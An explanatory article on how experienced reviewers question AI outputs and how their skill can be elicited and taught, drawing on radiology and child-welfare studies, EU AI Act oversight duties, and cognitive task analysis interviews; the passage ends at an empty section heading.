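# How experts' ways of questioning AI outputs can be captured and taught to other reviewers

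## Why expert checking of AI outputs is hard to pass on

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI systems to draft documents, score cases and recommend decisions, and they often have a person check the result before anyone acts on it. Some of these reviewers are much better than others at noticing that an output is wrong and finding out why. But little of what the better ones do is in any manual, and many of them struggle to explain it when a colleague asks. Work on capturing and teaching this skill draws on research into expertise, the psychology of how people use machines, and the law of AI oversight.

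In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool to draft a medication summary from each patient's records. An experienced pharmacist sees that one summary lists the full dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. She rejects the summary because the tool took the patient's kidney function from the admission note, and a blood test two days later showed that the kidneys had become much worse. At the full dose, the drug would build up in the patient's blood. The summary itself shows no sign of the error, since it reads well and agrees with the admission note.

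One rule worth teaching a new colleague is to look up the latest kidney result for drugs of this kind. It would have caught this error, but it won't help with a different one next week, such as a drug that a doctor stopped yesterday and the tool still lists. The pharmacist also had perhaps forty summaries to get through that morning, and she did not apply every rule she knows to every line. Something made her stop at this one. It may have been the patient's age next to that dose, or a kidney figure that looked too good for someone on the other drugs in the list. A detail that prompts an expert to look closer or change a judgement is a *cue*. If someone asks her about it afterwards, she may be able to say only that the summary "looked off".

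### The basic terms

*Human oversight* means people monitoring an AI system with the ability and authority to question, correct or stop what it does. The pharmacist oversees the tool because she can refuse a summary and the ward has to act on her refusal. A clerk who files the same summaries but may not change them is not an overseer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) also separates overseers from users. A patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot is a user, and the person who watches those conversations for signs of danger is the overseer. A *reviewer* is a person who must judge an AI output, before or after someone uses it.

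*Tacit knowledge* is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend by her walk from across a street, but hardly anyone could write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Similarly, the pharmacist can say a great deal about kidney dosing, but she cannot fully explain why she stopped at this summary and not at the one before it. If she gives a reason later, she may have worked it out after the fact. Asking an expert for her rules therefore captures only part of her skill, and it is hard to tell from her answer how much.

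*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it leaves out, because a machine produced it. A familiar example is a new colleague who approves the full dose because the tool is usually right. Failing to notice that the tool had left a drug off the list would also be automation bias, and probably harder to train away, since there is no wrong line on the screen to look at.

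*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) note in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human factors research contrasts it with misuse and disuse of automation. Roughly, misuse is relying on a machine when it is wrong, and disuse is ignoring one when it is right. The two errors need separate counts because reviewers with the same overall accuracy can differ in how many wrong outputs they catch. Suppose that five of 100 summaries are wrong. A reviewer who approves them all makes the right call 95 times but catches none of the wrong summaries. A second reviewer, who rejects four of the five wrong summaries and four that are fine, also makes the right call 95 times.

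The same numbers may help explain why time on the job may not teach the skill. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would warrant, which they call "calibration debt". Smooth everyday use increases reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to reduce it. This mechanism is proposed rather than measured, since their paper is a perspective article and its curve is schematic, but it fits the pharmacy well. A newcomer who approves everything and never hears about the five bad summaries has good reason to check less over time. Kasneci and Kasneci also cite empirical studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations from the system did not reliably correct this.

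### Subject, tool and check

A person can know a subject, a tool's weaknesses, or how to check the tool's output without knowing the other two.

Suppose a pharmacist in her first month knows kidney dosing thoroughly. The AI summary gives her a normal figure for kidney function and a full dose. She knows from her degree that a full dose is correct for that figure, but the figure is out of date.

The engineer who installed the tool has the opposite problem. He knows that it relies on the admission note and can miss later results, so any summary may be out of date. But he does not know that an outdated kidney figure is dangerous for this drug and hardly matters for the next drug on the list. Working alone, he would have to flag everything, and the ward would soon stop reading his flags.

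Someone who knows both facts may still approve the summary, because knowing them doesn't show her how to check forty summaries in half an hour. She has to decide which lines to doubt, where in the record to find evidence that the tool did not use, which of two conflicting entries to believe, and when to stop looking. It is also easy to check badly while appearing careful. A conscientious newcomer who compares the summary with the admission note will find that they match, because the error came from that note.

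Ditz and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they ask who should oversee AI. Domain experts such as doctors or judges can evaluate particular outputs, and other people can learn to detect AI failures without being expert in the task. In their medical example, one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals judge individual outputs. This division of labour is sensible for many faults, but it may not catch the kidney error, which a reviewer would notice only by considering a fact about the tool and a fact about the drug together.

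Knowledge is also only part of what an overseer needs. Ditz and colleagues take over four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues:

- epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the AI system and of what an intervention would do;
- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what comes out of it;
- self-control, which fatigue or threats can take away;
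- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do the job and for the right reasons.

Teaching mainly affects the first of these. Even a well-taught reviewer fails as a safeguard at the end of a double shift or when the ward ignores their rejections.

### Green's objection, and the reply

Much public policy assumes that reviewers can do all this. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two disputed kinds of US risk-assessment tool, one for criminal justice and one for child-welfare screening. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether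 to follow a risk score that supports releasing a defendant before trial.

Green argues that governments want the accuracy and consistency that algorithms promise, but also decisions that respond to the individual case. Keeping a person in the process seems to provide both, so human oversight becomes the condition for accepting an algorithm. Washington State, for instance, lets agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. This works only if people can do the job, and Green finds that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can. When policy documents do cite research, they mostly express reservations, particularly about people relying too much on algorithmic advice. Green reads the vast majority of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies call for.

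He derives a second flaw from this. If the safeguard does not work, a policy that depends on it gives false security, helps faulty tools get adopted and shifts blame onto junior staff. In the pharmacy, the hospital would keep a tool that regularly misses late blood results because a pharmacist signs every summary. If a wrong dose got through, the pharmacist who signed the summary would be blamed.

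Green describes people as researchers found them, but people may be able to learn what they cannot yet do. Some radiologists, for example, have worked out ways of questioning an AI result that differs from their own reading, which suggests that at least some people can acquire the skill. Ditz and colleagues list the skills and training of oversight personnel among the factors that effective oversight depends on, along with interface design, time pressure and clear roles. Their list is thin evidence for training because it identifies training as something to get right without showing how much it achieves. Only trials comparing trained with untrained reviewers can settle that.

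Even a very good training programme would not fully fix Green's second flaw, because skilled reviewers do not make an unsuitable tool suitable. Training also does not give reviewers the time, evidence and authority that Kasneci and Kasneci say they need for human review to be more than nominal. Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval before adopting it. Without such evidence, it should not build the algorithm into human decisions. This proposal is compatible with the reply about training, because it requires whoever claims that the reviewers are up to the task to prove it, and a successful trial of trained reviewers is the sort of proof an agency would have to bring.

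### What EU law asks

Green counted the European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act among the laws based on the assumption that oversight protects people. The proposal has since become law. The Act divides responsibility for AI systems it classes as high-risk between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

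Article 14 is about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as at 27 July 2026, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard or override the output, and halt the system. A summary tool that showed the source and date of every figure would help meet this requirement. However, people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and none of the five points describes how to check an output.

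The second paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define competence or specify how a hospital would demonstrate it. The Commission is to issue guidelines on applying both articles, but in May 2026 it still referred to guidance on these duties as forthcoming, in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover a different part of the Act.

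Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU product law, they start on 2 August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces a new clause that lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some of these products, where product law protects people at least as well. Osborne Clarke gives medical devices as an example of products already covered by EU product law. Whether a medication-summary tool belongs in this group would depend on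 its intended purpose and on how device law classifies it. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 4, the AI literacy duty that has applied to providers and deployers of AI systems in general since February 2025. Previously, they had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The reasons given in the recitals are that stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms.

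Until December 2027 at the earliest, the softer AI literacy duty is the main part of the Act that affects how well reviewers can check AI outputs. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course could satisfy that definition by teaching pharmacy staff that summaries may be out of date, without ever showing them how the experienced pharmacist found the blood test.

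Passing an expert reviewer's skill to a colleague takes several steps. Researchers or trainers first watch experienced reviewers at work, interview them about difficult cases and record how they reason as they review. This is called *knowledge elicitation*. They then decide which habits are worth copying, write them down as far as possible, and teach them to reviewers who lack them. Finally, testers give the newly taught reviewers a set of outputs whose faults only the testers know, and check whether the reviewers catch more errors without rejecting more good work.

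## Observing experienced reviewers at work

If a trainer asks a pharmacist how she checks an AI summary, she may well recite the procedure in the hospital handbook. Someone sitting next to her as she works would see her skip most of that procedure, stop at one line of the summary and open the laboratory results.

*Ethnography* is the study of people by spending long periods with them as they do their ordinary work. The ethnographer takes notes on real cases as they happen, asks short questions when the person has a moment to answer, and collects the documents and images that people work from. In the pharmacy, a field note might record that at 9.40 the pharmacist stopped at the kidney line of the eleventh summary, opened the laboratory results, sorted them by date and rejected the summary. The ethnographer might then ask why she opened the results, and keep a copy of the summary and the blood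 test.

Researchers then *code* the notes, labeling each passage with a few words for what happens in it, such as "checks the date of a source". They return to the notes as their list of labels changes. Over hundreds of cases, this can reveal habits that nobody in the workplace has a name for. Coding starts during the fieldwork so that an early surprise can change what the researchers look for next.

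### Radiologists at one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, used this method to study radiologists at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. They also collected radiologists' notes and drawings, along with vendor documents, regulatory filings and technical papers about the three AI tools in use. Some cases had no AI result, for instance during a technical outage, so the researchers could also see how the same radiologists reached a diagnosis without one.

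The researchers could hear much of the radiologists' reasoning because Urbanside trains medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Radiologists often explained to a trainee what they were looking at, which errors are common and how to avoid them. One told students that she scrolls quickly through the coarser images for an overview before turning to the finer ones. Radiologists may describe a tidier process to students than they follow late in a shift, but the researchers also watched them work and could compare the two.

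A manager who counted clicks would have concluded that all three departments were working with AI, because all the radiologists opened the AI result after forming their own opinion. The differences appeared when the researchers coded how the radiologists responded to the result, using labels such as "updating original diagnosis" and "quickly disregarding AI results". Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly let the AI result affect their conclusion.

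### What the lung radiologists did with an unexpected mark

Chest radiologists search CT scans for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be cancer. A CT scan is a series of cross-sections, or slices, and at Urbanside each scan came in two sets, one with five-millimetre slices and one with one-millimetre slices. Nodules look like small white circles, but so do hundreds of spots of normal tissue and bone on the same scan. In line with regulatory guidelines, the radiologist first reads the scan without the AI tool. She then clicks an icon, and the tool circles each place it classifies as a nodule.

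In most of the cases that the researchers saw, the tool and the radiologist disagreed. Sometimes the tool had not marked a nodule that the radiologist had found. More often it had marked a place that she had passed over, and it gave no reason. Her response went roughly like this:

1. She zoomed in on the marked place.
2. She scrolled forwards and backwards through the adjacent slices. A white spot that continues from slice to slice in a path is probably a blood vessel, while one that disappears abruptly is more likely to be a nodule.
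3. She changed the contrast of the image to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. She opened earlier scans, if the patient had any, to see whether the spot had changed. In one case a radiologist found that a three-millimetre nodule had been the same size five years earlier, and she felt confident that it was benign.
5. She adopted the mark, overruled it, or combined it with her own reading into a new conclusion.

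Lebovitz and colleagues use the term *AI interrogation practices* for the steps experts take to relate their own judgement to an AI result that differs from it.

In one case, a radiologist the paper calls Dr. T had finished his reading when the tool marked three possible nodules that he had not flagged. He went back to the CT images for each one and tried to understand the mark and how it related to his own view. He overruled one mark and added the other two to his diagnosis. The paper does not report why he made each decision, but a case of Dr. F's suggests one reason to overrule a mark. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks and found that both lay on protruding bits of bone, which can resemble nodules.

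With the tool's help, Dr. T reported two nodules that he would otherwise have left out, but he rejected another of its marks because he did not believe it was a nodule. He could reach his final answer only by looking at each mark separately.

He also reached it without learning how the tool worked. Another chest radiologist, Dr. V, asked how the tool distinguished nodules from other spots, but had no way to find out. The radiologists went back to the scan and examined the marked spot with the techniques they used in their own readings. This probably makes the practice easier to teach to other radiologists, who already have the techniques and need only the habit of applying them to marks they disagree with.

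It would be harder to carry over to the pharmacy. The radiologist has made her own reading before she sees the marks, but the pharmacist receives a finished draft and has nothing of her own to compare it with. The marks also show the radiologist where to look, while the pharmacist has to find the doubtful line herself in a summary of twenty drugs where every line looks alike. She has to find it before she can open the laboratory results behind the kidney figure, which is her equivalent of scrolling through the adjacent slices.

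Even in the chest department, checking does not remove every risk of relying on the tool. When the AI results for one scan failed to load, Dr. V messaged a technician, phoned after getting no reply, worked on another case while waiting, and only reluctantly wrote the report without the results. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that professionals who routinely change their minds to agree with an AI tool may reproduce its errors over time.

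### Why two departments did not do this

Breast radiologists look for cancer on mammograms, which are breast x-rays. Their tool marked suspicious areas with small shapes, and it too disagreed with them in most cases. They usually glanced at the marked area and moved on. Many marks fell on tissue they had already judged normal, and they dismissed these as false alarms. They didn't rely on the absence of a mark either. Dr. I explained that if an area worried a radiologist, the lack of a mark was no reason to skip a biopsy.

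The third department assessed bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. The radiologist compares an x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave an age in years and months, and the radiologists could not see how it arrived at such precision. Dr. D judged one boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. To find out why, she went over the x-ray and the textbook pages again, but she saw nothing new and kept her original answer.

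| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | High, with no time per case reported | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Evidence for a second look | CT slices in two thicknesses, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight mammogram images, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray and a textbook |
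| Radiologists' view of the tool | It catches nodules that they miss | It adds a step and mostly marks harmless tissue | Promising at first, then baffling |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigate, then adopt or overrule | Glance and dismiss | Look at the same image again and keep the first answer |

Lack of time is a plausible explanation for the breast department, since nobody can properly investigate several marks in under three minutes. But the chest radiologists were also under heavy pressure and spent the extra time anyway. Lack of time explains bone age poorly, because Dr. D took a second look.

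She struggled because she had nothing further to look at. A single x-ray has no adjacent slices, and she could not learn from the textbook why the tool's result was ten. According to published research, the algorithm can map the areas of the x-ray that mattered most to its result, but Urbanside had not installed that feature. A lack of evidence does not explain what happened in the breast department, however. Radiologists there could zoom in, compare images from different years and read the patient's history, and they did all of this when forming their own opinion.

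The radiologists' opinions of the tool fit how they used it in both cancer departments. The chest radiologists worried a great deal about missing a nodule, and a mark on the scan directly addresses that worry. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was dangerous than to find it, and an unexplained shape did little to help them decide. After years of seeing marks on harmless tissue, most of them considered the tool a waste of time. They may have been right, but the way they worked could also have contributed to their opinion. A radiologist who dismisses marks after a glance will rarely find out that one was correct, so she has little reason to raise her opinion of the tool.

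Lebovitz and colleagues propose all three factors as matters for further research. They found no great difference between the departments in general attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. But they studied only three departments, which differed in time, evidence and opinion of the tool simultaneously, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Trainers should still consider these factors, because a course in interrogating AI results would probably not help reviewers who have three minutes per case or a single image to check against.

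The researchers also could not say which department made better judgements, because they lacked the patients' long-term health outcomes. The breast radiologists may have saved time by dismissing useless marks, or they may have dismissed some cancers. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more images because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a week later Dr. L judged the area benign. This suggests the tool was right not to mark the spot, but only the patient's later health could confirm it. It is equally unclear whether interrogation made the lung diagnoses more accurate.

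### What child-protection screeners knew

Researchers in child protection have come closer to measuring results. When someone phones the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers have to decide quickly whether to send an investigator to the family. A call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who does not want an investigation has to go through an override procedure.

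Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied these workers through *contextual inquiry*, a shorter method related to ethnography in which the researcher acts like an apprentice, watching a skilled person do real work and asking about it on the spot. The researchers made two visits within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They asked the workers to think aloud while making decisions, but kept quiet while a screener was on the phone. They observed 32 calls, of which only seven led to a recommendation that used the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. Much of the detail therefore comes from what workers said about earlier cases. The researchers then grouped 1,529 codes step by step into four broad themes.

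The score is based on facts in the records, and the screeners asked what those facts meant for a particular child. Repeated reports about a family can push the score up, for example, but some screeners recognised "retaliation reports", in which two parents in a dispute keep reporting each other. One screener decided that a parent's old criminal record no longer mattered because the last decade was clean and there were other signs of a new life. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because the data included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so the workers overrode the score. Workers also sent an investigator to a family with a low score because the caller's account of a visiting relative was worrying.

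The tool receives these details only in a very crude form. Since 2018, screeners have been able to enter a category for the current allegation, such as "Neglect", but not the story the caller told them. Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment on training people in *critical use*, their term for weighing an AI prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

When a worker disagrees with the score, neither is necessarily wrong. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on the same fieldwork, explains that the workers were concerned with short-term danger to the child, while the model predicted much later events used as proxies for risk. A screener who closes a high-scoring case may therefore agree with the prediction and still think that nobody needs to visit this week. This complicates the idea of appropriate reliance, because a trainer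 must decide which outcome to judge the output against before teaching reviewers to reject wrong outputs.

The screeners knew much less about the tool than about the families. The agency had told them little about it because it worried they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They learned about the tool by guessing the score before running it, sometimes as a game, and by discussing surprising scores with colleagues in the open office. Some also calculated the score with and without a particular family member and compared the results. Given the agency's worry about manipulation, an official training manual is unlikely to have included this last technique, and observers had to sit beside the screeners to document it. Even with these methods, the screeners continued to find some scores surprising.

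Observation can also show who can act on a doubt. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency, reports that courts ultimately decide whether a foster child returns home or is adopted, while agency staff only make recommendations. Even staff who are good at spotting bad algorithmic results at that stage need the court to agree with them.

### Whether their judgement improved the results

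Some time after Allegheny introduced its tool, it turned out that a technical fault had been feeding wrong values into the calculation, including many incorrect zeros. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores. They calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one shown on screen, using records through the end of 2017.

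The workers often made the decision the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest this was sensible. Investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the cases they looked into whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

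Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66% of all cases the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and still to 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since their correct score could still have been fairly high. Below the top range, an overstated score made no clear difference to what workers did.

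These figures do not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. The screeners had listened to the call and could look up the correct records in the same system from which the tool had drawn its faulty values. If they formed their view of the family from those sources and gave the score limited weight, they would have investigated the understated cases more often without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the original data a key reason for the result, but could not test this because they were analysing past decisions. Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners rely on details that were not in the score, which supports this explanation. If it is right, giving the pharmacist quick access to the original blood tests may protect patients even if she never learns to recognise a bad summary on sight.

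Experience may also have mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people who join later will do as well. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine call screeners said they had never done the job without the tool. If the skill comes from years of unaided work, it will become rarer as longer-serving staff leave, unless someone records it and teaches it to others.

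Human judgement may also have made the decisions fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about Allegheny by the research group GroupLens, credits the workers with reducing the tool's racial disparities, whether or not they intended to. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived and found no significant change in racial differences in investigations. The two findings are compatible because the first compares workers' decisions with the tool's, while the second compares workers' decisions with and without the tool.

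The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which followed 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each call, and the trial randomised which households' risk scores they could see. The score summarised the family's history but not the current allegation. Before the trial, the workers practised on examples designed to stop them from relying on the score alone. In one, a child with no history has to be investigated because the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. In another, the child has a long history, but the call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

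Children whose teams could see the score did somewhat better afterwards. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first result is barely statistically significant and the second is not. The researchers had also registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The results are encouraging, but they come from one county, and the study would be worth repeating elsewhere.

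The teams improved without investigating more families or shifting their investigations towards families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the corresponding children in the control group, although the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they did visit, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams' written notes suggest that workers with the score talked slightly more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved workers some searching through old records and left them more attention for the current call. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

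People made the final decision in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of giving workers the score, and they did better with it than without it. Directly measuring what the workers added would have required a third group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that comparison statistically and concluded that workers with the score would probably outperform the algorithm alone. This estimate depends on more assumptions than the trial does, but the trial partly supports it, because the teams improved without following the score's ranking, so they must have been using other information to choose between families.

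The Colorado workers knew what kind of information went into their score, and at the end of the trial supervisors correctly recalled that it only summarised history. In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues met workers who had used their tool for years and still had to guess what went into its score. The Colorado trial did not vary how much workers knew about the tool, so we cannot tell whether this difference explains its result.

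### What watching leaves out

An observer watches the pharmacist approve ten summaries in a few seconds each, then stop at the eleventh. The observer can record the ten approvals but not the reasoning behind them. She may have considered the kidney figure in all ten and found it plausible, or she may not have looked. At Urbanside the students drew out some of this reasoning, and in Colorado the teams had to talk because they decided together. A pharmacist who works alone has no reason to explain her thinking aloud. Interrupting her to ask about every line would slow her down and might make her check things she normally skips.

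Rare errors are hard to observe. If a fault occurs in one summary out of 1,000, a researcher who watches 1,000 reviews has about a 63% chance of encountering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take around 3,000 reviews, or 75 mornings at forty summaries a morning. The researcher may also fail to recognise the fault. If the pharmacist misses an outdated kidney figure, the researcher will probably miss it too and record an ordinary approval. Allegheny's faulty scores were so useful because the researchers could work out afterwards which ones had been wrong.

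People may also behave differently when someone is watching. The pharmacist might open the laboratory results more often with a researcher beside her, or hide a shortcut that works well but breaks a rule. Kawakami and colleagues promised the workers anonymity and left even the participant codes off some sensitive quotations, which may have helped the workers speak openly. A long stay probably helps too, since few people can keep up an act for ten months. The decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed don't have this problem, because the workers made them before anyone thought of studying the fault. But those records contain only the decisions, so a researcher has to ask the workers for their reasons.

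## Interviewing experts about difficult cases

If an interviewer asks the pharmacist for her reasons in general terms, she will probably describe how she checks a typical summary, which has nothing wrong with it. Her experience also leaves her with little to report, because with years of practice the separate steps of a skill blend together and people carry them out without paying attention.

### How much experts leave out

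Researchers have measured this gap in surgery, where they can list the steps of a procedure and count the ones an expert mentions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. They compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps they had compiled with the help of three more surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and between three and four of the five decisions. They explained how to perform fewer than four of the 27 actions.

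The researchers then interviewed the same three experts using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview and observation methods that record the cues, judgements and strategies behind skilled work. When the experts described the procedure in their own words, they gave 20 of the 46 steps on average. Once the interviewer asked detailed questions, they reached 31. Some of this gain may have come from having a second try, and about a third of the steps were still missing.

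Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing when the main artery of the thigh is damaged. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them. The tenth, picked at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The other nine omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, and the interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than theirs. But only one surgeon had the interview, so much of the difference could be due to that surgeon's talent for explaining.

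Surgeons also seemed to remember more steps when they had the instruments at hand. An interviewer could easily give a pharmacist similar help by opening the actual summary and laboratory results while she talks. The pharmacist may need this help more than a surgeon does, because checking a summary involves few visible actions and many decisions, which are what the surgeons left out most.

### The critical decision method

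In the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, an interviewer asks an expert about one difficult case instead of the job in general. The interviewer takes the expert through the same case four times, as Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe in *Cognitive Task Analysis*.

The interview begins with the choice of a case. The expert must have made the decisions herself, and they must have affected the outcome. In a study of why emergency commanders sometimes fail to decide, the interviewer asked each commander for an especially challenging incident in which indecision had been a problem. An interviewer might ask someone who reviews AI outputs about one she nearly approved. The expert tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer steps in only if she drifts off the subject. The interviewer then checks whether anything relevant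 happened before or after the events she described.

The interviewer then warns her that the notes probably contain mistakes, asks her to correct them, and tells the story back to her. Together they draw a timeline of the turning points, on paper or with sticky notes that they can rearrange. The emergency commanders found the turning points by imagining a Hollywood film of the incident and choosing its key scenes.

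On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each turning point and asks *probes*, questions about what the expert noticed, what she made of it, what she wanted to achieve and what else she could have done. Interviewers prepare probes in advance, but they skip those that do not fit and make up others as they go. For AI review, a list might include:

- **Cues:** What first made you doubt it? What had you looked at just before?
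- **Expectations:** What did you think you would find when you opened the record?
- **Goals:** What were you most worried about getting wrong?
- **Evidence:** When the output and the record disagreed, how did you know which to believe?
- **Alternatives:** Did you consider correcting the output instead of rejecting it?
- **Experience:** Did it remind you of an earlier mistake by this tool?
- **Acceptance:** What would have made you accept it?

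In the final pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a study of referrals to intensive care, interviewers asked hospital consultants what a novice might have done, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. The consultants often recalled mistakes that less experienced doctors had made. With an AI output, the interviewer can also change one detail at a time and ask whether the reviewer would still have stopped. This is like a small experiment, except that the reviewer is only predicting what she would have done.

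Interviewers need to know the field reasonably well before they start. An interviewer who doesn't know that the kidneys clear some drugs will not notice when a pharmacist skips a step, and the pharmacist may simplify her account for a listener who seems lost.

### An invented interview with the pharmacist

In this invented interview, the pharmacist's first account takes less than a minute. She says the summary looked off, so she checked the blood tests, saw that the patient's kidney function had got much worse, and rejected the summary.

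The interviewer repeats the expert's account back to her, and she corrects the order of events. She had accepted the kidney figure and continued down the list, then gone back to it several lines later. Her first account left out that she had nearly approved the summary. The interviewer adds this turning point to the timeline, and would not have known to ask about it.

The interviewer asks the expert what first made her doubt the kidney figure. She mentions a treatment for high potassium, further down the list, that a doctor had started the day before. Failing kidneys are a common cause of high potassium, so the treatment did not fit with a normal kidney figure. She can now name the detail that made her think the summary "looked off".

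When the interviewer asks what she expected to find in the laboratory results, she says a newer kidney test. The doctor must have seen a potassium result before treating the patient's potassium level, and laboratories usually report potassium and kidney function from the same blood sample. She knew what to look for before she opened the results, which helps explain how she gets through forty summaries in a morning.

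The interviewer then asks how she decided which kidney figure to believe. She trusted the blood test because it was two days newer than the admission note and the nurses had recorded that the patient was passing less urine. She also noticed that the figure in the summary matched the one in the admission note, so she could tell where the tool had found it.

The expert rejected the whole summary instead of correcting the dose and approving the rest. She explains that a tool that had missed one late result might have missed others, so she no longer trusted the remaining lines. She would have accepted the summary if it had included a dated kidney result from the past day. A reviewer without years of experience could apply the same test.

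Finally, the interviewer asks what she would have done if the potassium treatment had not been on the list. She says she would probably have approved the summary. The trainer needs to hear this because another patient with equally bad kidneys and no potassium treatment might have received the full dose, even with the pharmacy's best reviewer on duty. The trainer should therefore teach her cue alongside the rule of always looking up the latest kidney result.

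Interviewing an expert only about errors she caught would be misleading. The trainer also needs to ask about summaries that the expert approved and later found to be wrong, and about good summaries that she rejected. Otherwise a habit that causes many false alarms could look like skill. Reviewers will probably talk about their own mistakes only if they trust that their manager will not see the interview.

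### Applied cognitive task analysis

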